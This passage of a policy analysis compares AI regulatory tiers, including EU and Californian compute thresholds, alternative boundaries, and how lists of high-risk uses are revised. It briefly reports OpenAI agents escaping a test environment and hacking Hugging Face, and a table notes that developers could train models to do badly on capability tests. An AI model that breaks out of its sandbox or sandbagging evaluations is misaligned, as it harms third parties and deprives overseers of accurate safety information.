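- a measure of how much harm the duties avert, for example from tools that become subject to them at different dates;
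- a list of products that companies withdrew or abandoned, with the reason and what people used instead.

The samples would also have to be large. With five harmful tools in a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be from 1.6% to 11%, so missed hazards could cost between about €31 million and €213 million. Harmful tools are likely to be rarer outside the tier than inside it, so the regulator should take a larger sample of the tools that nobody currently has to report.

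## Measurements against a numerical line: training compute as a tier boundary

A general-purpose AI model can end up in thousands of products, so its developer often can't name one intended purpose, and nobody can know in advance how many people it will affect. Lawmakers therefore sort these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which the developer can calculate before release.

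### Why lawmakers count operations

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them 40% busy. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. To reach 10^26 in the same time, the developer would need 100,000 chips. An inspector who knows the number of chips and the length of the run can check the total without seeing the model.

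Heim and Koessler (2024) write in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is useful mainly because regulators can know it early, measure it and verify it from outside. Larger training runs have also generally produced more capable models. But Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a model's capabilities are an imperfect proxy for its risk, and that compute is an even less direct one.

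The count also depends on numerical precision. Chips perform more operations per second on less precise numbers, and the wording of California's law doesn't distinguish between high- and low-precision operations. Two developers could use the same chips for the same month and report totals that differ severalfold because they trained at different precisions.

### The European and Californian lines

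Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. This is stricter than the exemption filter for high-risk uses, where providers decide for themselves whether they are exempt.

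The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, including the model's size, its results on benchmarks and its number of users. It can move the line by delegated act. The Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

California's SB 53 of 2025 sets its line at 10^26 operations of training compute. According to the California Department of Technology, this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify* that the law has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

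| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Main duties above it | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Publish a transparency report; with revenue over $500 million, also a plan for managing catastrophic risks |
| Can a developer contest its tier? | Yes, before the Commission | No |
| Can officials add a model below the line? | Yes | No |
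| Who can move the line? | The Commission | The Legislature |

California nearly chose adaptive designation. An earlier draft of its law would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but legislators removed that power. Under the final version, the Department of Technology only advises the Legislature on whether to redefine the law's scope, according to a later Assembly analysis.

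The department must give this advice by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. It must also match any federal definition that fits the law's purpose. These criteria favor compute over most alternatives because they cover how easily officials can apply a test but not how well it predicts harm.

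### How a fixed line ages

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, relayed a clarification from Anthropic that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, noted that "most" means the largest Claude models could still have exceeded 10^26 operations. Some of the models below that level had advanced the frontier, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

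Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put hundreds of test results on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability to about a sixth each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 15 months (ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years).

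The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, 28 months ago. At sixfold a year, efficiency has improved about 65-fold since then, so what took 10^25 operations now takes about 1.5 × 10^23. Even if the true rate were only threefold a year, the improvement would be about 13-fold, a tenfold saving would take 25 months, and the threshold would still be badly out of date.

The 15 months may also be too short because many new techniques help large training runs more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his invented example, a technique makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but makes a run of 10^20 only 1.1 times as efficient. A developer who copies a leading laboratory's methods in a run a tenth of the size might not get the full saving.

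Progress can also speed up between reviews. OpenAI recently published how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the testing organization METR, found that the models' prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Other measures of capability didn't accelerate as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and researchers disagree about what the gap means. The acceleration is still a reason to doubt that a legal line could safely be adjusted automatically at any constant rate, sixfold or otherwise.

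### How many models are above the lines

Public counts rely on outside estimates because developers rarely publish their training compute. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. It also forecasts that the number of new models above each line will grow every year.

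These counts could be too low or too high. Epoch AI cautions that its projections probably miss some models, because developers are less likely to document a model publicly once it is far behind the frontier. But Kaplan writes that outsiders have typically overestimated the compute behind Claude. That disclosure also weakens one of the main arguments for using compute as a tier boundary, that outsiders can verify it. An inspector with access to a data center's records could verify it, but researchers working from public information evidently could not.

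There seems to be no public record yet of the Commission designating a model below 10^25, accepting a rebuttal or moving the line. That is weak evidence about how the system works, because the Commission could fine these providers only from August 2026 and could accept a rebuttal with little publicity. California hasn't moved its line either. The first review of that line was still outstanding in the August 2026 version of the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an index of reports that agencies owe the Legislature.

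### Missed models and dated models

Most of this year's Claude models are potential hazards that the compute threshold would miss. A model trained with less than 10^26 operations needs no transparency report under SB 53, even if it is as capable as a larger model that needs one. Anthropic probably still has duties as a company if it has trained at least one model above the line. A rival that built equally capable models without ever crossing 10^26 would have none, and state officials could not change that without a new law.

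The threshold's false alarms are models whose capabilities are out of date. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A model of the same size and quality released today would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU, even though users could download better models for free. Controls on it would avert almost no harm, because anyone with bad intentions would use something else. The company that released it would have a good argument for rebuttal, since the model would not match the most advanced ones, but it would have to take that argument to the Commission and wait for an answer.

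The two errors require opposite corrections. To keep covering models with the abilities that worried legislators in 2024, the Commission would have to lower its threshold to about 1.5 × 10^23. That is close to the 10^23 that its 2025 guidelines treat as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so the systemic-risk tier would cover almost every general-purpose model. To cover only the leading models, the Commission would have to raise the threshold as training runs grow.

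Kumar and Manning tested a moving line that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover 14 to 16 new models each year. But a developer can't be sure before training where the line will be, because a rival might finish a larger run first. Dangerous models can also drop out of the tier as the frontier moves. If training a model that can help build a weapon takes 10^26 operations one year, such a model might fall below the line two years later while being just as able to help. A moving line therefore suits duties to study new capabilities, but a line that falls as training becomes more efficient is a better fit for duties to guard against a specific danger.

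Some failures do not depend on where the compute line is set. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. State officials said the incident didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That threshold is based on the harm done, so a lower compute line would not have made the incident reportable.

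### What could replace compute

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned from academic experts, compared thresholds based on the developer, the resources used in training, the model and its effects. It favored compute as the measure of training resources, preferably combined with other measures.

| Boundary | When a developer knows its tier | How to get around it | What it misses |
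|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Use more efficient methods, or learn from a stronger model's outputs | Small, efficient models |
| Pretraining loss | During training | Make the model worse at predicting unimportant text | Gains from reinforcement learning |
| Capability tests | Late in training or afterwards | Test carelessly, or train the model to do badly | Dangers that nobody thought to test |
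| Number of users | After release | Sell through other companies | Models that a laboratory uses only internally |
| Developer's spending or revenue | Before training | Split costs between companies | Cheap models from small firms |

Capability tests come closest to measuring the hazard itself. But their results arrive after the developer has paid for training, and a company that wants a lower tier has little reason to get the best performance out of its model. Most benchmarks also become too easy within years or even months, which led Ho and colleagues to develop a common scale. A legislature could set a threshold on that scale and replace individual tests as they become outdated.

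The number of users measures exposure, which training compute does not. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A user count works for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice, but not for a model that can find security flaws, because one user may be enough to cause a disaster.

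Spending is easy to know early. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes Michigan's House Bill 4668, which would ignore compute and cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. The $100 million threshold exempts small firms, even one that builds a dangerous model cheaply. The foundation, which favors light regulation, adds that developers will struggle if every state defines the frontier differently. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, combines several tests, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than 500 employees working on AI, and compute above 10^26 or a figure that a commission could adjust. It adds a separate requirement about the capabilities of the company's systems.

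OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing voluntary limits on development on pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text. Unlike compute, this measure reflects better algorithms, but it barely reflects training done after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such limits as one component among several but warn that developers could game them. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would have a worse measured loss but could still be extremely capable. Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might make models harder to align. He would combine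 tests of finished models with checks on whether they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors.

California officials are moving in a similar direction. In November 2026 they recommended state standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training, and a power to cap systems that design their own successors, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The cap would depend on what a model does, regardless of the size of its training run.

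### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a poor measure of risk, but they defend using a compute threshold to trigger notification and testing. They think the test results should then determine the heavier duties. Koessler and colleagues likewise argue that compute shouldn't be used directly in high-stakes decisions.

Using a compute line to trigger tests, and imposing full duties only on models the tests find dangerous, can cost much less than imposing full duties on every model above the line. Suppose 100 models cross the line and ten are dangerous. Full duties cost €5 million per model, and a notification with a standard set of tests costs €0.3 million. Imposing full duties on all 100 costs €500 million. Testing all of them and imposing full duties only on the dangerous ten costs €80 million, if the tests make no mistakes. Now suppose regulators lower the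 line to catch 200 more models, of which three are dangerous. Imposing full duties on all of these costs an extra €1 billion, or €333 million for each additional dangerous model. Testing them first costs an extra €75 million, or €25 million for each. A cheap first step therefore justifies a much lower line, which also takes longer to become obsolete.

California imposes fairly light duties above a high compute threshold, while the EU imposes heavier duties above a lower one. The EU's presumption works as a filter only if the Commission readily accepts good rebuttals, because otherwise every model above the threshold is subject to the full duties.

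Later testing can correct a compute threshold's false alarms but not its misses, because models below the line don't get tested. The EU's remedy is the Commission's power to designate models below 10^25, although the Commission first has to learn that such a model exists. It could find candidates cheaply by running public benchmarks on new models just below the line. California's only remedy is the yearly review. If the right threshold falls by a factor of six each year, a line that was right at one review is six times too high by the next, and 36 times too high if the Legislature takes another year to act on the advice.

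## How AI tiers are updated, and how fast

Officials revise a compute threshold by changing one number. A tier based on uses of AI relies on a list of activities, and to add an activity, officials must decide how much harm it does. The EU AI Act provides several ways to change its tiers.

| Tool | What it can change | Main limit | Used by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act under Article 7 | Uses listed in Annex III | Only within the eight existing areas | No |
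| Delegated act under Article 6 | Conditions of the exemption filter | May not lower overall protection | No |
| Yearly review under Article 112 | Nothing directly | Ends in a report | Once, in May 2026 |
| Guidelines on classification | How authorities read the list | Not binding | In draft |
| Amending law | Anything | Parliament and Council must agree | Yes, in July 2026 |

The tool meant for big, rare changes is so far the only one that has moved a tier.

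### Adding and removing uses under Article 7

*Article 7* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets the Commission add a use to the high-risk list if it belongs to one of the eight areas and poses at least as much risk as the systems already listed. To judge the risk, the Commission weighs factors such as how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused harm, whether the people affected can opt out, how much power the user has over them, whether a bad outcome is reversible, how large the benefits are, and whether other EU laws already deal with the problem. A program that ranks tenants for landlords would look risky on most of these factors. Applicants can't opt out, the landlord has power over them, and a family that loses a flat can't get it back.

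Article 7 doesn't specify which listed system is the benchmark. If it were the least risky one, many new uses would qualify. The Commission has shown how it reads the test in one case. It compared AI cameras that detect traffic offences with the listed police uses and found the cameras less risky, because a traffic fine intrudes less on a person's life than a criminal charge.

Removing a use from the high-risk list is harder than adding one. The Commission must find that the use no longer poses any significant risk and that deleting it would not reduce the overall level of protection. Suppose the high-risk duties cost the maker of a job-matching tool €300,000 a year and prevent €100,000 of harm. By the cut-off rule from decision theory, the use belongs in a lower tier. But deleting it would remove €100,000 worth of protection, so it fails the second condition. Read literally, Article 7 allows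 removal only if the duties provide no protection or another law provides the same protection.

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, a delegated act takes effect if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months or revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal.

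The Commission may not be able to use this power yet. The legislature postponed the start of the part of the Act that contains Article 7, and artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the article's starting date as 2 December 2027. If that is right, a new entry could not take effect before March 2028 unless Parliament and the Council waive the waiting period. The Commission describes its power without mentioning a starting date, so it may read the timetable differently.

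### The exemption filter and the guidelines

Article 6 lets the Commission add or loosen a condition of the exemption filter if it has concrete, reliable evidence that some listed systems are harmless. If such evidence shows that a condition lets dangerous systems through, the Commission must delete that condition. Most of this evidence would have to come from the providers who use the filter. The 2026 amendment made such evidence scarcer by shortening the entry these providers file in the EU's public database. They no longer have to summarize why they consider the system exempt or list the countries where they sell it. Authorities can still request the full assessment.

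Guidelines can change which systems count as high-risk in practice faster than a delegated act can. The Commission's guidelines were due by 2 February 2026, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The Commission published a draft on 19 May, 106 days late. It extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. No final version appears to have been adopted by early December. Secure Privacy expects regulators to start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it will need to document good reasons.

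Three borderline cases show how much the guidelines can decide:

- **Filing or ranking CVs.** The line between filing CVs and returning a shortlist depends on whether the software has begun to judge candidates.
- **Matching people to jobs.** The draft treats a tool more strictly when a caseworker runs it than when jobseekers do, although Annex III doesn't mention who operates it. The Commission could redraw this line if a study found that jobseekers rely on the tool as heavily as caseworkers do.
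- **Screening tenants.** A program that scores applicants on past rent payments comes close to evaluating creditworthiness, which Annex III covers, while one that scores their references does not.

The page for the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) says that the examples may be updated over time. Updating them doesn't require Parliament's consent, which makes examples the quickest tool available. However, a court can disregard them, and the examples can only be used to interpret existing entries.

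### The first yearly review

Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether the bans and the high-risk list in Annex III need changing. The Commission published its first assessment, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. The report proposed no change to Annex III.

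The Commission had asked the member states, consulted the public and searched a database of news reports about AI incidents. Most member states that took part saw no need for amendments, largely because the high-risk rules did not yet apply. The public consultation drew 547 responses, and about 20% of respondents wanted additions to Annex III or questioned its areas. The Commission described a substantial number of the others as satisfied with the list, but it counted people who left the question blank as satisfied, so the consultation is poor evidence of support.

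The Commission took 3,791 incidents from the database, all reported between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half were outside the Act or sufficiently covered by other EU laws. About 30%, or some 1,100, seemed relevant enough for closer study. Two thirds of these concerned practices that were banned or might deserve a ban, and one third concerned Annex III areas. The Commission gave only rough proportions because the incident summaries were often too short to classify.

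Many of the incidents belonged to a listed area but matched no listed use. Many of these were political disinformation campaigns that used fake videos. The Commission left these for monitoring, along with AI companions, self-help therapy chatbots, tenant screening, car insurance and debt collection. It replied that some of the chatbots count as medical devices, that the bans on manipulation may cover the most harmful ones, and that users must be told they are talking to a machine. It accepted that most of the rest fit no current entry.

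Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, calls the therapy chatbots the case the Commission couldn't classify, and notes that products of this type have caused documented deaths in Europe. Even if the Commission agreed, Article 7 would not help with a chatbot that fits none of the eight areas. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission need not report on adding areas until 2 August 2028, and only Parliament and the Council can add one. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Act's advisory forum already discussed AI companions in November as a possible subject for its work.

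The Commission waited mainly because it lacked practical experience. That is a fair reason not to judge whether the listed duties work, but a weak one for putting off decisions about unlisted uses, because enforcing the rules on hiring tools will produce no information about tenant screening. Providers must report serious incidents only for high-risk systems, so unlisted uses will still have the least data. The method can also reveal only uses whose tier is too low, because incident records can't show that a tier is too high. Few respondents asked for removals, and the Commission didn't examine whether any listed use still belonged on the list.

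### The 2026 amendment

While the review was under way, the legislature changed the Act directly.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply |
| May–July 2025 | The Commission gathers views for its first review |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes amendments, mainly to delay the high-risk rules |
| 2 February 2026 | The deadline for classification guidelines passes |
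| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and the Council agree on the amendments |
| 19–20 May 2026 | The Commission publishes draft guidelines and its first review |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The new bans apply |

The regulation postponed the duties for listed uses by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by a year. It took effect six days before the original date for listed uses. By then, a company that had planned around the published timetable had paid for most of its preparation, money it would have saved by betting on a delay.

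It also narrowed the term "safety component", which decides whether AI in a regulated product is high-risk. The old definition left providers unsure, and the legislature concluded that it risked covering systems that didn't belong. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes is excluded unless its failure would endanger someone. In a lift, for example, software that detects a person between the doors counts as a safety component, but software that decides which cabin to send does not. Software that closes the doors faster at busy times is meant only for efficiency, but it counts if a fault could crush a passenger.

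Machinery is no longer directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties and is covered by its own safety law instead. The Commission must add matching requirements to that law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament had wanted the same change for all the product laws. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations omnibus on AI* (2026) records that no governments supported this, because they feared that medical devices, toys and lifts would largely escape the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future. Schaefer (2026), in *Why the EU rewrote its landmark AI law*, says the result removes industrial uses from the high-risk requirements altogether. For machinery, that is true of the AI Act, but manufacturers will have similar duties if the Commission writes the new requirements in time.

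The amendment also gave the Commission a new delegated power to limit high-risk duties for products whose own safety laws already provide equal protection. The Commission must specify which duties can be limited by 2 August 2027, but it has no similar deadline for adding high-risk uses.

### How long the ban on sexual images took

The one clear move to a stricter tier was a ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). How fast this update was depends on when concern about these tools is taken to have begun.

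The press reported on the problem in June 2019, when a program called DeepNude turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes and its makers withdrew it within days. The ban applied almost seven and a half years later. Respondents raised the issue in the Commission's consultation, which closed in July 2025, over 16 months before the ban applied. It became urgent around the start of January 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualized images of real women and some children on the social network X. Parliament and the Council agreed on a ban four months after the scandal, and it applied eleven months after the scandal.

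The Commission could not have acted alone. It concluded in its review that the existing bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people did not apply, because these tools don't manipulate their victims into doing anything. Only a new law can change the list of bans. The EU treaties let the legislature delegate changes only to "non-essential" parts of a law, and outlawing a product is hard to describe as non-essential. The high-risk list would not have helped either, because image generators fit none of its areas and the aim was to stop these tools rather than require documentation for them.

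The legislature acted quickly because it was already considering a bill. The Commission had proposed the amendments in November for other reasons, without the ban. A separate law might have taken much longer, since the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

The ban also departs from the Act's usual reliance on intended purpose. A provider breaks it by selling a tool meant for such images, but also by selling a general image generator that foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. Two generators with the same stated purpose can therefore be in different tiers because one has effective filters, and a generator's tier can change if its provider improves the safeguards or neglects known misuse. This rule suits general-purpose tools much better than a list of purposes does, though courts will have to define "reasonable" safeguards.

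Tenant screening came up in the same 2025 consultation. If Article 7 applies only from December 2027, a tenant-ranking entry could normally take effect no sooner than about 32 months after that consultation closed, twice as long as the ban took. Article 7 is supposedly the quick tool, but it is slower here because the Commission doesn't have to use it and rejecting tenants doesn't cause a scandal.

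### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act lets the government add high-impact areas by decree. Operators must check in advance whether their systems are high-impact, and they can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the answer. The ministry has 30 days to reply and can extend that by another 30. The EU has no such service for its exemption filter, so providers decide for themselves and find out later whether an authority agrees.

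Confirmation on request reduces the incentive for "risk hacking" because an official sees the doubtful cases, but it does nothing about providers who prefer not to ask. The workload might be manageable. Reviewers couldn't classify 69 of the 628 German start-ups in the appliedAI Institute for Europe's study, so a ministry would have about 70 files to read even if all of them applied.

Korea's tier is also narrow in practice. When the law took effect in January 2026, officials said that fully self-driving vehicles were about the only products that clearly met the criteria, because a person still makes the final decision in most other uses. On that reading, a hiring tool might fall outside the tier if a recruiter can overrule its scores, even though the tier lists hiring. The ministry also said it would not impose fines for at least a year, so there is little evidence yet on whether the list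 is too narrow.

Colorado took the opposite approach, with a broad definition and no power to adjust it. Its 2024 law classed an AI system as high-risk if it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision about matters such as employment, lending, health care, insurance or housing. Tenant ranking would have been covered from the start. Developers and users would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The governor signed the law that May but asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on changes and in August 2025 postponed it to the end of June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, which starts in January 2027 and relies mainly on notices, explanations and a chance for human review.

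The high-risk tier in the 2024 law therefore never applied to anyone. After two years of argument, there was still no data on whether its duties were too heavy, because the legislature could only keep, delay or replace the whole scheme.

| Design | Who can add a use | Who can remove one | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans | Parliament and Council | Parliament and Council | Two added |
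| EU high-risk list | Commission, within eight areas | Commission, if no significant risk remains | No use added or removed |
| South Korea, high-impact areas | Legislature, or government by decree | Legislature; government for areas it added | In force, with a grace period on fines |
| Colorado, 2024 law | Legislature | Legislature | Replaced before it took effect |

### Planned adaptation

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, studied how to build revision into a rule from the start. They found few US health, safety and environmental programmes that both committed to revising their rules and worked to produce the knowledge they would need. One example is the limit on fine particles in outdoor air, which US law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review every five years with advice from independent scientists. Between reviews, the government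 has paid for large studies of the health effects. The agency has often missed its deadlines, but it has lowered the yearly limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997 to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024.

The AI Act meets only half of this definition, because it requires the reviews but has no comparable research programme. The Commission expects the evidence to come from regulatory sandboxes and enforcement. The 2026 amendment gave member states until August 2027 to set up their sandboxes, a year later than planned, and the high-risk duties start only after that. The next review would be better informed than the first only if somebody deliberately tested unlisted products.

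Bennear and Wiener (2019), in *Adaptive Regulation*, distinguish rules that officials revise at their discretion from rules that adjust automatically when a measurement changes. Article 7 is discretionary. An automatic version might add a use to the high-risk list if at least 5% of a random sample of products fail a bias test two years in a row. It would have dealt with tenant screening without waiting for a scandal, and it could also remove uses whose samples kept passing. But the rule would be only as good as its test, because providers would train their products to pass and harms the test didn't measure would never trigger a change. Automatic adjustment of a compute threshold has the same weakness. Bennear and Wiener also discuss the drawbacks of adapting, such as the need for monitoring and the uncertainty that frequent changes create for companies.

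### Comparing static lists and adaptive designation

#### Speed upwards

Adaptive designation is in principle much faster than legislation, since a delegated act needs only three to six months after the Commission adopts it. US drug officials can act faster still, scheduling a substance temporarily in little more than a month. So far, however, the EU has made two additions by statute and none by designation. This is weak evidence against designation, because the Commission's power is new, may not be usable until 2027, and doesn't extend to bans. The record does show that a power without a deadline or a trigger may go unused. Legislatures are fast when victims are visible and a bill is already open to amendment. For hidden harms such as discrimination, designation is more promising, if officials have to decide and give reasons.

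#### Moving down

A legislature can lower a tier for any reason, and the EU's legislature did so in 2026 for machinery and many components. The European Commission can lower one only under conditions that are almost impossible to meet. Drug scheduling is also biased against lowering tiers, and that bias can last for decades, as it has with marijuana.

Whether this matters depends on how often designations are wrong. Suppose officials suspect ten uses. A harmful use that stays unlisted costs €10 million a year, and a harmless one that is listed costs €3 million a year. A legislature takes four years and then lists exactly the harmful ones. The Commission lists all ten after 18 months. If six are harmful, the legislature's delay costs €240 million. The Commission's delay costs €90 million, and the four harmless uses it listed cost €12 million a year until it removes them. The Commission's approach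 then costs less overall if it removes them within 12.5 years. If only two of the ten are harmful, it has to remove the other eight within about two years to cost less. A body that designates on weak evidence therefore needs an easy way to remove designations, and Article 7 doesn't provide one.

#### Predictability

The strongest argument for a static list is that it gives companies certainty before they invest. The 2026 amendment and the Colorado law weaken this argument, because both legislatures rewrote the timetable shortly before the duties were to start. The EU could delay again. Missing technical standards were a reason for the last postponement, and the European Parliament's research service reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026.

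Designation under published criteria changes one entry at a time and gives months of notice. Companies near a tier boundary still face more uncertainty than under a fixed list, but they can estimate it from the criteria. Korea's confirmation procedure further reduces that uncertainty for anyone who asks.

#### Lobbying

Opening a statute to fix one problem lets others ask for changes too. The law that banned sexual images also delayed the high-risk duties and took machinery out of them. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reports that the consumer group BEUC criticized the deal as weakening key protections, while the trade associations CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called it a missed opportunity for deeper simplification. Schaefer sees a broader political shift behind the deal. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had praised the original Act for its European values,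 but she praised the revised one as "a simple, innovation-friendly environment".

The best argument for designation is that it considers each use separately. Opponents of a proposal to list tenant screening would have to argue about the evidence on tenant screening instead of trading it for a concession elsewhere. Designation also changes the default, because a statute adds a use only if a majority votes for it, while a delegated act adds the use unless Parliament, by a majority of all its members, or the Council, by a qualified majority, votes to block it.

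Defenders of static lists can reply that agencies are lobbied too, with fewer people watching. Under REACH, the EU chemicals law, campaigners found that industry met Commission members far more often than civil society did, and restrictions stalled for years after the scientists had finished their work. Companies that can't win a vote against a listing may still persuade officials never to propose it. A legislature's bargains are at least public, and voters can punish those who made them. This argument is strongest for bans, which decide what companies and governments may do to people, and weaker for adding another kind of scoring software to an area the legislature has already judged dangerous, where the open question is mainly how much harm the software does.
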